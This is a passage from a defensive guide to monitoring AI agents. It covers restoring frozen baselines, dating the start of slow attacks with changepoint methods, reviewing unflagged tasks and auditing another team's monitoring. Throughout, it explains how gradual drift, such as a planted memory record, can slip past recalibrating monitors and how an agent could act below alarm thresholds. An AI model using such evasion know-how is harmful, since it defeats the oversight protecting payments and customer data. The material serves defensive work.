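The first step is to freeze the baseline, because each recalibration replaces more of the clean data in the window. Rescoring requires logs that go back at least to the snapshot. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot reconstruct an attack that lasted four months. Companies should also keep several old snapshots, since an attack may have begun before the latest one.

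The restored baseline will be out of date if the company has also changed the agent's model or bought a competitor since it was saved. In that case, the old baseline can serve while staff build a new one from tasks they have checked. Staff also have to remove the cause of the shift, such as a planted memory record, before resuming automatic updates.

### Estimating when the change began

The last day on which a CUSUM's running sum was zero gives a quick estimate of when a change began. This estimate tends to be late for slow changes. If the invoice agent's record count rises by 0.1% a day, the rise takes ten days to exceed the CUSUM's allowance, so on average the sum doesn't start to grow until then.

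Fitting a line to the daily medians works better. The software tries every possible start date, fits a flat line before it and a steady rise after it, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. If there is a long stable period before the change, the standard error of the estimated date is roughly

2σ / (b√n) days

where σ is the random error in a daily median, b is the daily rise and n is the number of days since the change began. For the invoice agent, σ is 2% and b is 0.1%. After 120 days the standard error is about 3.7 days, which gives a 95% margin of about a week either way. After only 22 days the margin is about 17 days, so a team that catches an attack early will know less about when it started.

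Real changes may not follow a straight line. Ordinary dating methods also assume that the amount of data was fixed in advance, but here the alarm determined when the data ended. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) presents a method that accounts for this. The method produces a set of plausible start dates that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided that the alarm came after the change. Saha and Ramdas prove that this condition is unavoidable for any detector that would eventually raise a false alarm.

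That method needs some knowledge of what the data looked like before the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method takes each possible start date and examines the observations from that date on. If the change began on that date, these observations all come from the new behaviour and their order shouldn't matter. Order does matter if the change began later, because the early observations then come from the old behaviour. A betting score like the bankroll described earlier accumulates evidence that order matters, and the method rules out a date when its score gets high enough. The team can treat everything before the earliest remaining date as unchanged.

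Saha and Ramdas tested this on a sequence of 399 white wines followed by red ones. The earliest possible change point that the test did not rule out was wine 387, so a winery that had switched supplies by mistake could release the first 386 as white with 90% confidence. Running a similar test backwards gives a date after which the data probably belongs entirely to the new behaviour. After a merger, a team could build its new baseline from data after that date.

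A slow attack breaks the method's assumptions, because behaviour keeps changing after the start date and the order of the observations still matters. The method could then rule out the true start date and give a later one as the earliest possible, so the team would treat some of the attacker's data as clean. *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) warns that models built for abrupt changes can misdate gradual ones. If such a model also updates itself during a slow change, it can lose its description of the earlier behaviour and miss the change altogether. Browne's alternative explicitly models when a gradual change starts and stops, but someone has to specify the kinds of change to expect in advance.

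Restoring a baseline that is too old is safer than restoring one that is too recent. A baseline from a month before the attack's estimated start causes some extra false alarms, but one from a week after that date still contains part of the attack.

### Reviewing what raised no alarm

In the slowest replay test, the alarm-count rule took about four months to react. Over 120 days of that rise, about 1,670 of the invoice agent's tasks would exceed the original threshold of 64 records. The rolling threshold would flag about 1,290 of them, leaving about 370 unflagged. Reviewing those 370 tasks at five minutes each would take about 31 hours.

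Other harmful tasks may have read fewer than 64 records. Starting from a task known to be harmful and searching for others with the same sender, recipient or bank account is a more efficient way to find them than checking a random sample. If reviewers check 300 of the remaining tasks at random and find no harmful ones, 1% of those tasks could still be harmful, or nearly 1,200 over the four months.

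Many organisations would struggle to do this. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey by Salt Security, another vendor, in which more than six in ten respondents thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent had done the previous day.

Restoring the baseline also leaves the agent's past actions in place. The company still has to recover wrong payments and notify customers whose data the agent disclosed. In a survey by the data-security vendor Rubrik, 88% of respondents said they couldn't reverse their agents' actions without disrupting their systems, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*.

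### Questions for assessing another team's system

An outside assessor can ask the following questions without knowing much about the statistics.

1. Which reference is fixed? The team should be able to produce a stored baseline and the date on which someone approved it. A 90-day rolling window doesn't count.
2. Who can change that reference? The list should include software accounts as well as people, and neither the agent nor the recalibration software should be on it. If reviewers have approved every proposal they ever received, ask how long they spent on each.
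3. What data can enter the next baseline? Find out what happens to flagged tasks, and what share of the data one supplier or one agent could contribute. Check the smallest group that has its own baseline. For a rolling 99th percentile that admits every task, anything above 1% is too much.
4. How far could the baseline move in total before a person had to approve it? The answer should be a number measured from the fixed reference, such as the invoice agent's 74 records under a 15% cap. "At most 10% per update" is not an answer. Once there is a number, ask what harm an agent could do while staying below it.
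5. What happened in the slowest replay test? If the team has tested only sudden changes, ask it to add a rise of 0.1% a day to an old log and run the full system, with recalibration switched on.
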